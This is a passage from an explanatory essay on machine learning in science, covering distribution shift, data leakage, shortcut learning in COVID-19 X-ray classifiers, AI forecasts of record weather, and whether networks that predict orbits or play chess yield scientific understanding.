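These guarantees hold only if the test cases resemble the cases the model is used on. When the two differ, researchers call it distribution shift. Suppose the 500 hand-labelled images come from summer and the 10,000 others from winter, when the network overstates the share by 10 points instead of 4. The true share is then 30%, but the method still reports 36% plus or minus 2.9 points. Versions of these methods exist for some kinds of shift, but using them requires knowing something about how the data changed.

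Ordinary regression fails in the same way. Suppose the true rule is y = x² and all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 1. The best straight line is y = x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range, and a test on new data from the range would confirm this. At x = 3, however, the line gives 2.8 when the true value is 9. More data between 0 and 1 would not fix this, but data from around 3 would, as would knowing from physics that y grows with the square of x, just as the distance a stone falls grows with the square of the time. Such a physical constraint, if correct, is most useful where nobody can collect the data.

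The guarantees also do not hold if information about the test cases reached the model during training, which is one form of data leakage.

### Tests that leak

Zhang and colleagues' network, trained on random labels, shows how much leakage can inflate a test score. The network had learned nothing useful, but it would score about 55% instead of 10% if half of the test set were copies of its training pictures.

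Leakage is usually harder to spot than this. Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types, including these:

- A study of tissue samples put samples from the same patient in both the training set and the test set, although the aim was to make predictions for new patients.
- A model for predicting high blood pressure had access to whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

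Even choosing the best of several models can leak information. If 20 models all have a true error of 5% and a researcher tests each on the same 100 cases, the best one will typically have a measured error of only 1% or 2%. That model needs to be tested on new cases before anyone reports its error.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews that had identified leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. A cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 collected more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

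These counts do not show how many conclusions were wrong, so Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed one field, civil war research, in detail. Four of the 12 studies claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old standard method, and only those four had leakage. One of them had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four. In the other, the advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

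The complex models included random forests and a related method, AdaBoost, so the problem is not limited to deep learning. Leakage also inflated the scores of logistic regression. But Kapoor and Narayanan found that more flexible models exploited leakage more easily, and a network that can memorize its training set is among the most flexible models.

Finding these errors required inspecting the code and data, but not a trained model. Careful handling of the data is enough to prevent them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated training from testing, and report that the answers would have exposed all four errors. Princeton University's *REFORMS*, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, offers broader reporting standards.

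### X-ray classifiers that recognized the source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to find out what such networks had learned.

In the training data, the 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 came from one American hospital. The 408 positive X-rays came from a separate collection, taken mostly from scientific papers and websites. A network could therefore get every answer right by recognizing which collection an image came from. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek called this "worst-case confounding".

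On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.992 on new images from the same two collections. DeGrave and colleagues report that it scored 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. The first test accurately measured performance on a mixture of the two collections, but no doctor will ever encounter that mixture.

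DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the network was using by making saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of the letters differed between the collections.

To check this, they copied a letter from a positive X-ray onto a negative one. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, four raised the estimate more. The network also used the height of the patient's shoulders in the picture.

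This kind of error is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works in the training data but isn't reliably connected to the task. Inspection helped here because the Spanish test showed that something was wrong but not what it was. Inspection can also help find shortcuts that a test at a new hospital would miss because they still work there. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that recognized the patient's sex would do better than guessing in both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize sex equally well in images from new hospitals, and they concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of disease.

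*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientists should check whether a model relies on meaningful patterns or on artifacts. But a map showing that the model focuses on plausible parts of an image is weak evidence that it relies on meaningful patterns. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying the X-ray. The system's maps highlighted areas that radiologists considered important, yet Bassi and Attux's experiments still showed bias from the datasets.

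Inspection can find a shortcut, but removing it usually takes better data. DeGrave and colleagues recommend training on X-rays collected and processed in the same way as those the system will be used on. Data that only look similar are not enough. Networks they trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on new Spanish images but 0.70 on the other collections. The positive and negative Spanish cases came from the same region, but the negative ones came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and at different times.

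DeGrave and colleagues found that logistic regression had just as large a gap between the two tests, so using a simpler classifier does not solve the problem. But its inputs were 1,024 features computed by a network trained on ordinary photographs, so this is not a clean test of whether a method without deep learning would have made the same mistake.

A traditional regression would use variables that somebody had chosen, such as the patient's age and a radiologist's score for cloudiness in the lungs, but it could still learn a shortcut. In the first dataset, patients in the collection that contained COVID-19 cases were about ten years older on average than the others, so a regression would give age too much weight. But a critic could see age in the list of variables and object to it. A network that takes raw pixels as input can use cues that nobody would have listed, such as the style of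 a letter in the corner of the image, and so nobody thinks to check them.

The harm was probably small in this case. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such systems was likely rare or nonexistent, since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### Weather beyond the record

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of distribution shift, because it is more extreme than anything in a place's past data. Traditional forecasts solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations don't change when the weather passes an old record. AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so one might expect them to fail when a record is broken.

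A 2026 study by a different Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm this. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the study compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were good overall, but they underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the new record. The study concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

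Two groups disputed this in October 2026. The AI models in the study gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39°C. This forecast is below the record even though the chance of a record is 50%, and it is 3°C too low whenever the record is broken. HRES follows one possible course of the weather instead of averaging over many, so it will sometimes predict 42°C. Any method that minimizes squared error, including linear regression, would give the same forecast as the AI models here. The AI models' errors on records may therefore have nothing to do with deep learning or extrapolation.

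A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for land temperatures in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every temperature for the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record was set, 0 if not).

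| Forecast | Records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

The statistical correction is a simple regression, fitted separately at each location. It prevented most of the complete misses, so physical equations alone had not made the original ensemble reliable for extremes. But the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and the AI ensembles had better overall scores.

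A statistical check needs correct labels, but the labels for extreme weather are uncertain, so the results depend on which data are treated as the truth. Measurements don't cover the whole world, so researchers use reconstructions that combine them with a physical model. Wessel and colleagues used two reconstructions, which contained about 796,000 and 623,000 records for 2022, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Both AI ensembles beat the physics-based one when judged by the first reconstruction, which had also supplied some of their training data. Results against the second were mixed. When judged by measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7 to 19% on the Brier score for records, although half of the station records were still higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles.

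Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. They used a score that covers both the chance of a record and its size. For heat records, all four beat the physics-based ensemble by 18 to 34% two days ahead, but by only 2 to 10% ten days ahead. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead.

They also found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from occasions when no record fell, because the model gave fewer false alarms. When a record did fall, its forecasts were slightly worse than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but someone planning for a heatwave would also want to know how well the model forecasts the records that do fall.

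The best evidence here for physical equations comes from wind forecasts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reconstruction they used. This result could still partly reflect the averaging problem. The studies compare whole forecasting systems with different training data and starting conditions, so they cannot show how much a network would gain from built-in physics.

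These checks also leave open how well AI models extrapolate. When London broke its temperature record in July 2022, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too low 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to the temperature that occurred. But the AI models had trained on weather from the whole world, including places where such temperatures had occurred before, so their success may not show that they can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them.

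## Whether accurate prediction brings scientific understanding

A scientist can have good reason to trust a prediction without knowing why the predicted event will happen. A tide table for a harbour lists the times of future high tides and shows that they come about 50 minutes later each day, but it doesn't explain the delay. The delay occurs because the Moon's gravity raises the tides, and the Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns. After 24 hours, the Earth has to turn for about another 50 minutes to bring the harbour back to the same position relative to the Moon.

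Explanatory understanding is philosophers' term for grasping why something happens. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) combines several accounts of it into a list of conditions. To understand an event, a person must have an explanation of it, meaning an argument that leads to the event and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The explanation must be at least roughly correct, and the person must accept it for good reasons and be able to reason with it. For example, someone who understands the tides can work out that their daily delay would roughly double if the Moon went round the Earth twice as fast, which can't be read from a tide table.

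### Opacity or a weak link?

In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that scientists can use a network to understand things in the world even if they do not understand the network very well. In Sullivan's view, the limit on this understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

Sullivan's argument starts with ordinary programs. Suppose a climate model has to calculate factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which of several ways the programmers chose to do this, as long as it works. Sullivan then considers Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Whether the model explains segregation in real cities depends on why real families move, not on the details of the program.

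Sullivan thinks networks are similar. Researchers know how they trained and tested a network, and saliency maps give them a rough idea of what it responds to. How much the network adds to understanding then depends on how well evidence connects the patterns it uses to what it predicts. A network that recognizes skin cancer can add to doctors' understanding because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to disease. A network that predicts many diseases from hospital records adds less, because less evidence connects its patterns to causes.

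Tim Räz and Beisbart replied that networks are not like factorials. The rule for factorials fits on one line, but nobody can write down a rule for recognizing handwritten digits, and the rule a network follows is too complicated to reason with. Nobody chose that rule the way Schelling chose the rules of his checkerboard. Saliency maps don't explain the network's rule, since each map covers a single picture, and some methods produce similar maps even after researchers scramble the network's weights.

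Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can make accurate predictions, suggest possible explanations, point researchers in useful directions and show how things in a field are related. But they argue that none of this amounts to explanatory understanding, because a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. For example, a model fitted to hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Anyone who took the pattern as an explanation would conclude that asthma protects pneumonia patients from dying.

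This case gives some support to both sides. The researchers noticed the pattern because one of their models was a list of readable rules, so being able to read a model helped. But the rule was clear and still misleading, and seeing what was wrong with it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, which is knowledge about the link between the model and the world. Räz and Beisbart conclude that understanding a model and understanding its link to the world cannot be cleanly separated.

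They are less convincing when they suggest that a proved bound on a network's error would make it unlikely that the network relies on accidental correlations. The COVID-19 classifier could have had an excellent error bound, because its shortcut worked on all data from the source it was trained on.

### What a weather network would have to contain

Beisbart's later paper considers a scientist who trains a network, has good reason to trust its predictions and knows little about how it works inside. One example is a set of 32 networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to forecast the weather around the world. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Beisbart writes such a forecast as an argument, roughly like this:

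1. The temperature, pressure and other inputs have certain values now.
2. Later values depend on the present ones in the way the network calculates.
3. So tomorrow's temperature will have a certain value.

The argument may be sound, but it doesn't explain tomorrow's temperature, because premise 2 isn't recognizably a law, a cause or a mechanism. In a conventional simulation, premise 2 would be the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, which also explain how water flows through a pipe. The network might contain something equivalent, but unless scientists know what it is, they can't accept it as an explanation or reason with it. Beisbart compares this to trusting that a friend knows where the party is without knowing yourself.

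One could object that many people who run conventional simulations don't understand them either. Beisbart answers that somebody had to know the relevant laws to build the simulation, whereas people can train a successful network without knowing them.

Researchers have sometimes extracted a scientific law from a trained network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

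Scientists can also use a model to infer an explanation without finding one inside it. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger describe a random forest trained on the Earth's temperature record. It reproduced the observed warming when its inputs included the effect of human activity, but not when that effect was left out. If the model represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that people caused at least part of the warming, and scientists can draw that conclusion without examining its decision trees. Sullivan's view fits this case well, because the main doubt is whether the model represents the climate accurately.

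Beisbart thinks it could be reasonable to infer that a network contains the right explanation if it predicted successfully in an extremely broad range of cases, but not for the networks scientists typically use. An experiment on simulated planets shows how the inference can go wrong.

### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling stones and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

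They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Next, they trained the network on small amounts of data for related tasks. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. In one test they gave it 1% of the gravitational forces on the planets of our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. In another they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The correct formula is

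F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. When the researchers instead used a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the search found Newton's law every time.

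The researchers concluded that the network relied on rules of thumb that differed from task to task. They found a possible reason in networks trained on the board game Othello, which usually predicted legal moves but tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. These networks had apparently learned what they needed to predict a legal move and not much more.

The search for a formula is a harsher test than it seems, because a planet's own mass has very little effect on its orbit, so the training data contained little information about it. But the force is proportional to that mass, and the comparison model had it as an input. Two other results partly answer this objection. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of its mass, and the predictions were still poor.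 They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably affects the other's motion. The search then gave m₁/eʳ. This force at least weakens with distance, but at the wrong rate. Doubling the distance should always divide the force by 4, but this formula divides it by 2.7 between distances 1 and 2, and by 7.4 between distances 2 and 4.

### Kepler's network and Newton's

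*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as if it were a word. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate a force that depends on distance.

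Liu and colleagues gave their networks the actual coordinates and added noise to the training data so the networks learned to cope with small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. The table shows how accurately the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the network's activations, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
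|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done. With only two, it could not fit an ellipse reliably, but two positions show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, which is enough to calculate the next position using Newton's law.

The networks with more past positions made more accurate predictions. If every recorded position contains some random error, continuing the line through the last two gives an error about 2.2 (√5) times as large, while fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the error. Someone who chose the most accurate network would therefore have chosen one that represented the force less well.

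These results show that transformers can learn to represent the force, so Vafa and colleagues' finding does not hold for all networks. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's law requires only two, which is a mild case of "explanation in, explanation out". Their simulated stars also all had the same mass, which made the problem easier. The earlier experiment tested whether a network would apply Newton's law to a new task, and being able to read the force from a network's activations does not show that it would.

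Both groups also knew what to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires this knowledge, and that a fully automatic physicist would have to find the important quantities and write down the law without help. In a field whose basic laws are still undiscovered, researchers would not know which quantity to look for in the network's activations.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

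Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract knowledge that people did not already have. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Their method had four steps:

1. Look for directions in AlphaZero's activations that correspond to particular plans, preferring directions that involve few neurons. Each direction is a candidate concept.
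2. Keep the concepts that contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
3. Of these, keep the ones that another AI program can learn and use.
4. Find positions that illustrate each concept and turn them into puzzles for people.

In one of these positions, most players would use a rook to capture a piece on the right side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row, which lets it regroup its pieces on the left. In AlphaZero's evaluation, this is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

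Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve the puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four became better at finding the moves it chose. Their comments suggested that they understood at least some of the ideas behind the moves, which often combined familiar chess concepts in ways that went against the usual human principles.

This is good evidence that some of what a network has learned can be passed on to people, but it doesn't show how much. There were only four players, and if each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The researchers had also kept only concepts that another program could learn, so the study provides little evidence about concepts that are harder to teach. And a player can learn to find a good move without being able to explain why it is good.

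Doing the same in science would be harder, according to a book excerpt summarized in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a skill they could not fully explain to their colleagues.

### Solutions that no physicist understands

The same excerpt quotes Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen. Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". Krenn finds this prospect unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, but also thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

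AI systems are getting better at physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues, who collected unpublished research problems that would each take a leading physicist about a day to solve. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

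Physicists had already solved these problems, so the test doesn't show that AI has found anything beyond human understanding. But Krenn's dystopia could also come about if AI produced understandable solutions faster than people could study them. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that we can't, or simply don't, understand. If a model solved 1,000 research problems and each solution took a physicist one day to study, working through them all would take about four years, so most might go unread.

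### Is prediction enough?

In an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, Grace Huckins (2026), a journalist who trained as a neuroscientist, observes that prediction and understanding in science advanced together for centuries, but AI has begun to make prediction possible without understanding. Scientists have already used AI to design possible new drugs and to help paralysed people speak again, without always knowing why its predictions are right. Huckins asks whether science should still try to understand the universe if prediction alone can improve people's lives. According to Stanford's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* (2025), Huckins had argued in an earlier prize-winning essay that AI and large datasets are bringing practical advances but may not be deepening our understanding.

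Prediction is enough for some purposes. A paralysed person whose device turns brain signals into speech can tell at once if it produces the wrong word. A possible new drug has to pass the same trials whether a chemist or a network proposed it. It would be hard to justify withholding the device or the drug until somebody could explain the model.

Nobody can check a climate forecast for 2100 in time to act on it, and the climate by then may be unlike anything in the training data. Scientists then need to know which relationships will still hold, and they can learn this from a good explanation. Explanations also help answer questions nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Newton's law of gravity applied to much more than the orbits of planets, while Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly but was little use for calculating the forces behind them.

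Krenn's objection doesn't depend on any of these uses. A physicist who wants to know why the planets move as they do won't be satisfied by more accurate predictions of where they will be. Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the AlphaZero study, has a similar reason for trying to learn from networks, although this may not work in science. She wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and enjoy understanding it deeply.
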